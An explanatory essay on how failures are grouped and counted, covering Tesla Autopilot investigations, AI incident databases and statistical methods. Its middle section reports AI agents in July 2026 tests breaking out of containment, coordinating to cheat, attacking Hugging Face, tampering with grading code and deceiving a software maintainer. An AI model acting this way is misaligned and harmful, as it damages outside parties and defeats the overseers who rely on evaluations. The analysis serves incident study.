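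In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation into 11 crashes with a more striking similarity. In each, a Tesla using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit something at a scene where emergency workers were dealing with an earlier incident. Most happened after dark, near flashing lights, flares or cones. A natural explanation was that the lights had confused the cameras. That September, Tesla sent its cars an update to detect emergency lights at night, and NHTSA asked why the company had not declared a recall.

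NHTSA then looked at other kinds of Autopilot crashes. By June 2022 it had reviewed 191 and set aside 85 because other causes seemed more important or the information was too poor. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver appeared not to have responded adequately to the road ahead. NHTSA was now investigating whether Autopilot made it too easy for drivers to stop supervising it. Emergency scenes were one setting where this happened.

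Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The recall notice described the defect as controls that might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

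When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467 formed three groups:

| Kind of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver turned off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
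| The car left the road where the surface was slippery, for example from rain | 145 |

It is debatable whether these three groups of crashes reflect one defect. A camera that watches the driver's eyes might prevent many crashes in the largest group. A clearer signal that Autosteer has switched off would help more with accidental disengagement, and refusing to operate on wet roads would help with skidding. Under the CVE list's repair rule, these separate repairs would suggest three flaws. NHTSA had a reasonable case for treating the groups together, because in all three, drivers relied on a system that did too little to ensure they used it within its limits. However, describing a defect more broadly makes it harder to say what would repair it.

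On the day NHTSA closed the old investigation, it opened another into whether the recall update had worked, and it soon listed 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. It also noted that drivers could reverse part of the remedy. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019 and awarded $243 million against the company.

NHTSA has separate investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. It opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, and another in October 2025 after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. These may involve different faults in how the cars perceive the road. Both again raise the question of whether drivers were watching, which investigators could overlook if they focus on a different kind of mistake in each case.

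### Surface likeness and missed links

When some countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did, they knew little more than that two new planes of the same model had crashed minutes after take-off. They were right, but such surface similarities can mislead. On 12 November 2001, two months after the attack on the World Trade Center, an airliner crashed in Queens, New York, killing 265 people. Many people suspected terrorism, but investigators found that the co-pilot had moved the rudder so violently that the tail fin broke off. The false alarm did little harm, since the authorities closed New York's airports for only a few hours.

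A wrong guess about the mechanism does more damage when it ends an inquiry. If NHTSA had accepted that emergency lights were the mechanism, Tesla's September 2021 update might have looked like a complete fix, even though it would not have helped the driver who wasn't watching when a truck crossed the road in daylight.

Software that groups records by their wording is especially prone to this mistake. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) applied four such methods to 3,494 incident records from the OECD. Six groups appeared consistently: autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, deepfakes, ChatGPT and similar tools, social media, and algorithmic bias. Most of these are products or technologies. The methods' results matched most closely for autonomous vehicles, but all four used the same text, and crash reports share a vocabulary. Such a group can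 include crashes caused by a failed sensor, a distracted driver or another motorist's mistake. Meanwhile, the arrest over a mistranslated post and the arrest over a false facial match would probably be put in different groups, although the police trusted a machine too much in both cases.

Filing failures by harm leaves out the flights and drives that ended safely. The Lion Air crew who landed safely on 28 October had faced the same fault as the crew who died the next day. If failures are filed by company, it is harder to see a mechanism that competitors share. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, after two fatal crashes in which Fords hit stationary cars at night. The investigation resembles the one into Autopilot, but NHTSA keeps defect cases separate by manufacturer because each manufacturer has to carry out its own recalls. The NTSB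 had treated inattentive drivers as a problem for the whole group when it made its request to six carmakers in 2017. Filing by product would separate two chatbots even if their mistakes may come from a shared cause inside their models.

When investigators search for related AI incidents, missing a recurrence seems more dangerous than suggesting a false link, because they can check and discard a false link but won't check one that nobody has proposed. A surface similarity is enough reason to investigate whether two incidents are linked. Counting them as one mechanism should require evidence of how each came about, such as the flight recorder data from the MAX crashes, because wrongly merging them can hide a cause that still needs repair.

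Editors should record the most specific cause the evidence supports, along with the harm, and mark the cause "potential" where they are guessing. Software can later turn a precise label into a broader one automatically, as MITRE did for years, but it can't recover a precise cause from a record labelled only "robustness". For many AI incidents, the evidence will support only a broad cause until the companies involved release more of what they know.

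## The agent break-ins of July 2026, counted in different ways

OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government have published unusually detailed accounts of AI agents that attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. An *agent* here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. Readers can use the accounts to count the same failures in several ways, although some totals remain uncertain.

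### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by finding a weakness in a program. METR, an independent evaluator, and the research group Redwood Research later examined what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

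That week was part of a longer episode. OpenAI says its agents had been using such message boards since May and kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

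The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate case on 28 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

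UK AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. It says these were not 19 separate incidents, because they formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained effort by Mythos 5.

### Six totals

The table covers the Hugging Face attack, the event of 19 July and the UK AISI test.

| Unit | OpenAI's test and computers | UK AISI's test | Total |
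|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | About 700, plus up to 5 | 10 | About 710 |
| Intrusion | At least 2 | None established | At least 2 |
| Organisation harmed | At least 2 | Depends on the meaning of harm | At least 2 |
| Evaluation run | Perhaps 700 | 10 | Perhaps 710 |
| Developer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanism | Disputed | Disputed | 1, 2 or more |

Counting *agents* helps show how readily copies of a model join in when others misbehave. About 58% of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack. The total rises from about 710 to about 1,210 if it includes agents that only used the board to cheat. The five agents of 19 July may already be among the 700. The total is a poor measure of the damage, though, because OpenAI could have started twice as many agents without doubling the harm to Hugging Face.

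A security team would rather count *intrusions*, meaning unauthorised entries into somebody's systems, because each one needs its own investigation. What 700 agents did to Hugging Face counts as one intrusion. The entry into OpenAI's computers is another, but it is unclear whether 19 July was a new break-in or the continuation of an earlier one. Modal may be a third company to add. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, names it alongside Hugging Face but gives no date for the breach.

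Counting *organisations harmed* shows who may need a warning or compensation. Hugging Face and OpenAI were two such organisations, and including Modal would make three. For the UK test, the AI Incident Database lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as harmed, although UK AISI found no real-world harm. The size of these groups is unknown, so even the database's broader view of harm doesn't give a total.

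*Evaluation runs* show how often a test goes wrong. UK AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, a rate of 3%. OpenAI's test has no comparable rate because the published findings don't give the number of runs in which agents never used the message board. Runs also influenced one another in both tests. In UK AISI's test, an agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

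A regulator can use the number of *developers* to see how many companies have to change their models. There are two, OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from OpenAI misbehaved in both tests, so adding the two columns would count the company twice. Two organisations also ran the tests, but they were OpenAI and UK AISI.

Counting individual *actions* would be much less useful. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, says that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Each of UK AISI's 19 actions is a whole step that went beyond the test, such as approaching a real person, so it would be meaningless to add the two figures. IST also attributes 15 of 17 actions in the UK test to Mythos 5, while UK AISI itself attributes 17 of 19.

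### How the databases divided the events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has at least six records about OpenAI's agents in 2026, and most of them concern other events.

| Record | Event | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1604 | Break-in at Hugging Face | 12 |
| 1633 | Unsanctioned actions in the UK AISI test | 4 |
| 1668 | Use of a German programming wiki, DSEWiki, for coordination | 3 |
| 1707 | Access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 6 |
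| 1803 | Compromise of an OpenAI chip-design server | 1 |
| Number not given | Use of a Vanderbilt University link shortener | 1 |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in the same record. This only partly fits the AIID's rule for bounded operations. UK AISI deployed both models on the same challenge in the same few days, but the models came from different developers and did different things. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI described its model's two actions as using the internet in ways that the test prompt prohibited. That is a long way from deceiving a software maintainer. (UK AISI says the agent had no specific instruction against using the open internet, so the prompts may have differed between runs.)

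The single record is still defensible. The AIID's preference for splitting depends on independent documentation, and here both models' actions were documented in one investigation, which UK AISI treats as one incident. A separate record for GPT-5.6 Sol might not even qualify as an incident if its two actions came nowhere near causing harm. But the single record can mislead anyone who uses the records to compare developers, because 1633 adds one to OpenAI's total and one to Anthropic's, although Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The record also starts on 26 July, while UK AISI's account starts on 25 July. Both dates could be right if the first day's actions did no harm.

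The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, dated 24 May, is about DSEWiki, where agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits. People could easily mistake it for a record of the July break-in, because one of its three reports is an OpenAI post with "Hugging Face incident" in the title. Editors attached the post as OpenAI's response, as their rules allow. Keeping 1668 separate from 1604 also follows the rules, because the victims and dates differ. The editors linked the Vanderbilt record to 1668 as a similar incident rather than as a variant, which also seems right because the victims differ and the system in 1668 is identified only as "AI agent systems".

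The event of 19 July is harder to place. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as harmed in both incident 1604 and incident 1803. The title of 1803 is about one agent and a chip-design server, which doesn't match the five agents and grading code of 19 July. The database's rules would permit adding the event to 1604 as a later development of the same episode, or giving it its own record because it has a distinct date and victim.

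The OECD's monitor divided the same events differently. Its entry of 31 July groups several breaches by OpenAI's agents, including the one at Hugging Face. An August entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), combines escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In September, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the wiki takeover with the Hugging Face attack, which the AIID records separately. If the monitor's unit is the event, its software has made both kinds of mistake. It split the Hugging Face attack between at least two entries and merged it with an event about six weeks earlier. Late articles are a likely cause, because journalists who wrote about the wiki in September also mentioned the more famous attack.

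### The case for one recurring failure

The investigators looked for motives mainly in the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the Hugging Face attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. They mistakenly thought the scorer might fail them if it detected that they had cheated. UK AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

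Both developers first described their failures as security problems and later put more of the blame on the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In a set of Anthropic cases separate from the UK test, Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures. By September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had found two faults in the models' behaviour: *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness* in pursuit of a task.

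The test conditions were alike as well. According to IST, in all the cases some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. Agents in both July tests also faced tasks that seemed impossible by permitted means. The OpenAI agent that started the message board had decided that its task had no legitimate solution, and in some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the same.

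The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected to the task.

| OpenAI model | Rate | Anthropic model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
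| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

They also recreated the moment before Mythos 5's attack in July and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even though it usually said an attack would harm someone when asked separately. When explicitly told not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

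### The case against

IST's three conditions explain why the agents could do damage, but not why they tried to. All 122 of UK AISI's runs had open internet access and no cyber filters, yet investigators found no unsanctioned action in 112 of them. In some of the other ten, the agent already had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The agents also reached the internet in three different ways, each a separate problem for a different security team to fix. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, UK AISI had deliberately allowed access, and in Anthropic's own cases somebody had left a connection open by mistake.

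The agents' reasoning also differed. Mythos 5 tended to reason that its targets were simulated and therefore part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents recognized that they were cheating and tried to make it look legitimate. A model that persuades itself an action is allowed may need different training from one that breaks a rule and hides it.

Coordination is a less convincing difference. Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a single Claude working alone, whereas OpenAI had hundreds of agents at work. But in the UK test an agent offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge, so Claude may have worked alone because it had no opportunity to collaborate.

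The eight models tested did not include the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the experiments covered a model responsible for only about 5% of it. The resemblance between developers depends on how the question was asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and behaviour.

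The CVE list's repair rule would also count two flaws, because whatever Anthropic changed did not help OpenAI's models. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors, but rose with each new OpenAI model in the table. Uncertainty about the improvement weakens this argument, since the newer Anthropic models more often recognised that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to a real person.

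Even Anthropic's own cases may not share a mechanism. Anthropic counted seven runs as four incidents, grouping four of the runs into one because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target each time. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Mythos 5, in its incident, continued despite most hints that the environment was real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause.

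### Which events belong together

The best-supported link is between Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test and its conduct in Anthropic's earlier evaluation. Separate investigations found that the same model had the same habit of explaining away evidence that the targets were real. A list that groups failures by mechanism should probably join those two cases first. The AIID's record 1633 instead groups Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reasonable for a list of events because both models took part in the same test.

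The OpenAI and Anthropic events can fairly be described as sharing one mechanism only at a high level, where an agent with a very hard task goes beyond its limits when its surroundings allow it. People who design tests can use that description, since better isolation and live monitoring would help whichever model they run. But it is so broad that it may also cover failures other than break-ins. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that on 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while performing example tasks on random web pages. That agent also acted on the real world in a way nobody wanted, though it had no difficult challenge to solve or scorer to fool.

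Developers need to know what in training produced the behaviour, and on present evidence they should count the OpenAI and Anthropic failures separately. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. If investigators traced both companies' failures to the same feature of training, such as rewards for finishing impossible tasks, developers would have a much better reason to count them as one.

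## How the unit of counting changes a base rate

UK AISI could say that about 8% of its July runs included unsanctioned actions because its staff knew both the total number of runs and how many included such actions. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs would have given an average of about 16 actions per hundred runs, not the probability that a run includes one.

A base rate is a count divided by an exposure. The count has to use the same unit as the question, and the exposure has to cover the same systems, places and dates as the count.

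A crash rate depends on whether it counts collisions or the cars involved in them. Suppose a city's drivers cover 100 million miles and have 200 collisions, each between two cars. That is two collisions per million miles, but four crashed cars per million miles. A small fleet of equally safe robotaxis that drives a million miles in the same traffic should have about four collisions, nearly all with human drivers. An analyst who compares those four collisions with the city's rate of two per million miles will wrongly think robotaxis are twice as dangerous.

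Counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison avoids this mistake, but the analyst still has to choose which crashes to include. Jang describes a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that compared the crashed-vehicle rate of Waymo cars, over 7.1 million miles with no human driver, to a human benchmark. The Waymo rate was 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury, but 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. Both figures cover the same miles, so the difference between them comes entirely from which crashes are counted.

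Often nobody publishes the exposure. NHTSA doesn't require companies to say how many automated vehicles they run or how far the vehicles drive, so its crash data give counts but no rates. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may also report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. NHTSA has warned that the number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric". IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, has asked the agency to require companies to report miles travelled in a standard way.

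#### Users or messages

Even when the exposure is known, the same behaviour can have several rates, depending on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often conversations show signs of a mental health problem. The estimates show how changing the unit changes the rate, although the signs they count are not model failures.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
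|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so that row doesn't compare exactly the same thing.)

Gizmodo converted the percentages in the first row to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. Counting messages therefore gives a smaller percentage but a larger total than counting people. The average user sent roughly 22 messages a week, and the average affected user sent about three that showed these signs. Both 0.01% and 1.8 million are accurate, so someone could make the problem look small or large by choosing which figure to quote.

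A health service estimating how many people may need help should use the figure for users, while a company deciding how many reviewers to hire for flagged messages should use the figure for messages. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

### Ten vulnerabilities with one identifier

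In security, vulnerability counts often differ because databases group flaws differently. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier, while another gives each its own. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, call this *abstraction bias*. They considered it the most common source of problems in vulnerability statistics, because researchers rarely understood that the databases counted in different units.

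Seven years earlier, Christey (2006) had already advised against comparing two databases until both had made their editorial policies clear and somebody could adjust for the differences, in *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"*. After a few hours of checking, he estimated that OSVDB would have about 50% more records than CVE for the same underlying vulnerabilities. For example, if several programs in one product were open to SQL injection, OSVDB's editors made a record for each program and CVE's editors combined them. Other organisations made several records for one vulnerability when it affected several suppliers.

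A 50% difference doesn't matter for some purposes. If OSVDB always had one and a half times as many records as CVE, both would show the same percentage change from year to year and rank products in the same order. These comparisons can mislead when the ratio varies. Suppose CVE identifiers rise from 4,000 one year to 5,000 the next, while the average number of vulnerabilities per identifier falls from 2 to 1.6. Identifiers rise by 25%, but there are 8,000 vulnerabilities in both years.

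Something like this may have happened in a real dispute. NSS Labs, a security testing company, used CVE identifiers to argue that vulnerability disclosures had declined for five years until a sudden rise in 2012. A post on the OSVDB blog objected that one CVE identifier can cover 66 or more vulnerabilities, and gave OSVDB's own totals:

| Year | Vulnerabilities in OSVDB | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,879 | |
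| 2010 | 8,835 | +12% |
| 2011 | 7,565 | −14% |
| 2012 | 8,919 | +18% |

On these figures, disclosures had already risen in 2010, so there was no steady decline to end. But the post goes too far in treating every statistic based on identifiers as invalid. Its own suggestion, to assume two vulnerabilities per identifier, would double every yearly total and leave the trend unchanged. The two databases may also have covered different software, and the post doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of grouping.

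#### When one series contains two units

Christey also warned in the letter that a database's counts from different periods may not be comparable, because its editors may have changed their policy. For example, the CVE Program doesn't apply new rules to old identifiers, so a chart of the CVE list covering 20 years combines entries split by bug type with entries split by repair.

In June 2025, NHTSA ended most duplicate reports in its crash data and set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles. Merging the duplicates in the older data corrects for the first change but not the second.

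An analyst can often repair such a series by recounting a sample under the new rules. If 200 entries from the last year of the old rules would become 260, multiplying the older totals by 1.3 makes them roughly comparable. That factor becomes less reliable for earlier years, because the mix of flaws may have been different. A new sample every few years would show whether it had changed.

### One bad update and 91 failures

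Changing the unit also affects how reliable the rate is. Imagine a company's chatbot handles a million sessions while the company issues 20 updates. The chatbot invents a court case in 100 sessions. Nine of these failures are unrelated to one another. The other 91 happen in a single afternoon, after a faulty update that the company withdraws by evening.

The 100 failures came from ten independent episodes, so the rate is 10 per million sessions if the company counts episodes and 100 per million if it counts failures. Both rates are correct, but a user who wants to know the chance that a session went wrong needs the second, which is one in 10,000.

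Any such rate is uncertain because another million sessions would not produce the same number of failures. If failures happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. An analyst who treats the 100 failures as independent will therefore report a standard error of √100, or 10, and a range of roughly 80 to 120 failures per million sessions.

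That range is far too narrow, because 91 of the failures had one cause and would have appeared or not appeared together. To allow for this, the analyst squares the size of each episode, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(9 × 1² + 91²) = √8,290 ≈ 91

The standard error is about 91, nine times as large as before and almost as large as the total.

#### The model behind the calculation

The formula comes from the *compound Poisson* model, in which episodes happen independently and each contains a random number of failures. Insurers use the same model for car accidents, which lead to claims of different sizes. Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, describe it for particle physics, where researchers often give recorded events different weights.

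The derivation takes one size of episode at a time. If episodes of size *w* happen λ times on average, their number has a variance of λ. Each contributes *w* failures, and multiplying a quantity by *w* multiplies its variance by *w*², so the failures from these episodes have a variance of *w*²λ. Episodes of different sizes are independent, so their variances add up. For all sizes together, with λ now the average number of episodes:

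- average number of failures = λ × the average of *w*
- variance = λ × the average of *w*²

In the example, the best available estimate of λ is 10. The average size is 10 and the average squared size is 829, so the average total is 100 failures, with a variance of 8,290. Bohm and Zech also define an equivalent number of events, which is the square of the average total divided by the variance. Here it is 10,000/8,290, or about 1.2. The company can therefore estimate its failure rate from the 100 failures about as precisely as it could from one or two independent failures.

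A standard error of 91 still gives a poor picture of what might happen next. Doubling it in the usual way produces a range from −82 to 282, and there can't be fewer than zero failures. Bohm and Zech point out that the familiar bell curve is a bad approximation when there are many small weights and a few large ones. One of their alternatives is to simulate new totals. For each episode that occurred, the computer draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with an average of one, and includes the episode that many times. In the example, nearly everything depends on how often it includes the large episode:

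| Large episodes in the next million sessions | Chance | Failures, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 9 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 2 | 18% | 191 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 282 or more |

Even this table assumes that large episodes happen once per million sessions on average. The company has seen only one, which is compatible with any average between about 0.03 and 5.6 per million sessions.

These calculations are right only if the failures were grouped correctly. If the 91 failures looked alike but had separate causes, the right standard error would be 10 after all. If an editor overlooks a shared cause and records 91 episodes, the rate will look much more precise than it is.

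The people looking for failures can also create clusters. According to Christey and Martin, one researcher with simple but effective methods caused a large spike in August 2008 in reports of symlink vulnerabilities, in which an attacker abuses a file that points to another file. A standard error calculated as if the discoveries were independent would have made the spike look highly significant, even though software had not suddenly got worse that month.

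Sessions may also be the wrong denominator for the large episode. If twice as many people used the chatbot but the company still issued 20 updates, there would be no reason to expect more faulty updates, but each one would cause about 182 failures instead of 91. The company would do better to report one faulty update in 20, along with the number of sessions it affected.

### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

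So far the count has included only known failures. *Capture-recapture* estimates how many are missing from it. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches. Say one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 are on both. A third of the incidents on the second list are also on the first. If the first list catches a third of everything, its 200 incidents imply a total of 600:

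200 × 150 / 50 = 600

Together the lists contain 300 different incidents, so another 300 are on neither.

The estimate is very sensitive to mistakes about which incidents are the same. If the analyst overlooks ten true matches, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. If the analyst accepts ten false matches, the overlap rises to 60 and the estimate falls to 500.

| | Overlap | Different incidents seen | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
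|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten matches overlooked | 40 | 310 | 750 | 440 |
| Correct matching | 50 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Ten false matches | 60 | 290 | 500 | 210 |

Ten mistakes change the number of incidents seen by about 3%, but the number missing by 30% or more.

Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, proposes correcting for such mistakes by checking a random sample of one list by hand. Suppose the software finds an overlap of 42 incidents, which implies a total of 714. Someone checks 50 of the 200 incidents on the first list and finds three overlooked matches and one false one, a net shortfall of two. The whole list is four times as long as the sample, so the overlap should rise by eight, to 50, and the estimate falls to 600. However, sampling adds uncertainty. In Račinskij's simulations, the corrected estimate had two to three times the relative standard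 error of an estimate from perfectly matched lists.

The lists also have to use the same unit. If one list has a single record for a fraud campaign and the other has a record for each of its three victims, the overlap could be counted as one or three, and better matching software wouldn't settle which is right.

#### Why two news-based lists are not enough

Even with perfect matching, the method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not affect an incident's chance of being on the other. Incident databases that rely on news coverage break this assumption, because an incident reported in a major newspaper is likely to appear in all of them, while one with no coverage will appear in none.

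Suppose 6,000 incidents happen but newspapers cover only 300. One editor finds 200 of the 300, and another independently finds 150. Their lists should have about 100 incidents in common, so the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 200 × 150 / 100, or 300. This is the correct number of incidents covered by newspapers, but it leaves out the 5,700 that newspapers didn't cover.

In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) note that several news-based databases of deaths caused by police list nearly the same cases, so comparing two of them would suggest that hardly any deaths were missing. They instead compared *The Guardian*'s database with official records based on death certificates. For 2015, they found 599 deaths only in the newspaper's list, 36 only in the official one and 487 in both.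 This implies that about 44 deaths (599 × 36 / 487) were in neither, for a total of 1,166.

Those lists are not fully independent either, since journalists and coroners both rely on what the police tell them. When Feldman and colleagues assumed a very strong connection between the lists, the total rose only to 1,233. The estimate changed so little because *The Guardian* had found almost every death in the official records, which suggests that few deaths were missing from both lists. If the lists had overlapped less, the estimate would be much less stable.

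A third list helps to reveal dependence. Hardstaff, Clough and colleagues (2018), in *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates*, studied outbreaks of norovirus, a stomach bug, from seafood in England between 2004 and 2011. They first settled what counted as the same outbreak. Two organisations' records matched if they named the same establishment and place and were dated within two weeks of each other. This gave 193 different outbreaks on three lists. Applying the simple formula to their counts for each pair of lists produces very different totals:

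| Pair of lists | Outbreaks on each | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 75 and 115 | 43 | 201 |
| Second and third | 66 and 115 | 18 | 422 |
| First and second | 75 and 66 | 8 | 619 |

The first and third organisations heard about most outbreaks from local government, so an outbreak on one list was likely to be on the other, and pairing those lists gives too low a total. The second heard mostly from hospitals and other health services. Its list overlapped so little with the others that pairing it with either probably gives too high a total. Two methods that allow for these connections give totals of 360 and 480.

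Large outbreaks almost always appeared on more than one list, so the overlap between lists is a poor guide to how many small outbreaks are missing. Hardstaff and colleagues recommend using at least three lists where possible. For AI incidents, a third news-based list would add little. Insurance claims, court records or companies' own logs would be more useful, because they can include incidents that no journalist heard about.

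### The chance that the next failure is new

Someone deciding whether to keep investigating may care less about how many incidents are missing than about the chance that the next one will be of a kind nobody has seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of that chance is the number of *singletons*, events that are the only one of their kind, divided by the total number of events.

I.J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the German Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

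One simple argument is to imagine each of 100 events in turn as the last to happen. That event would have been the first of its kind only if it is a singleton, meaning that no other event is of the same kind. If five of the 100 are singletons, then five of the 100 possible last events would have been new, so it is reasonable to expect about a 5% chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

Sorting the same failures into narrower categories raises the estimated chance that the next failure will be new. An editor who sorts 100 failures into broad kinds, such as "invented court case" and "wrong medical dose", may find five kinds that occur only once, and will put that chance at 5%. Another editor who also separates them by chatbot and by the user's profession may find 40 categories that occur only once, and will put it at 40%. Neither editor is wrong, because the first is estimating the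 chance of a new broad kind of failure and the second the chance of a new combination of failure, chatbot and profession.

With the 5% result, a safety team may conclude that it has seen nearly every kind of failure and should focus on repairs. With the 40% result, it may keep searching for new failures and not notice that many of those it counts as new share a mechanism.

A related formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds nobody has seen yet. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use it to work out how many useful fragments of a prompt their search has not yet found. If *f*₁ kinds have appeared once and *f*₂ have appeared twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least about *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / 2(*f*₂ + 1). The figures below continue the example:

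| | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen | 12 | 60 |
| Seen once | 5 | 40 |
| Seen twice | 2 | 9 |
| Chance that the next failure is new | 5% | 40% |
| Kinds not yet seen, at least | 3 | 78 |

Spangher and colleagues also had to decide when two fragments were the same before they could count them. They did this by comparing the fragments' words.

False splits are especially harmful here because a duplicate that an editor fails to recognise often becomes a singleton. Biologists who identify species from DNA have the same problem, because misread DNA can make a common microbe look like a rare one. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a correction by Chiu and Chao, who ignore the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. An editor could try the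 same with failures, but only if the larger groups are reliable.

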